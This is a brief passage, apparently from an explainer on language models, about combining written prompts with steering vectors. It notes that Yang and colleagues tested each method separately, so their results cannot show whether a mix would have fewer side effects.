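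Engineers can combine prompting with steering. In earlier tests of format requirements, adding a steering vector to a written instruction worked better than the instruction alone. Yang and colleagues tested each method separately, so their curves don't show whether a prompt with a little steering would have fewer side effects than either method alone at the same concept rating.
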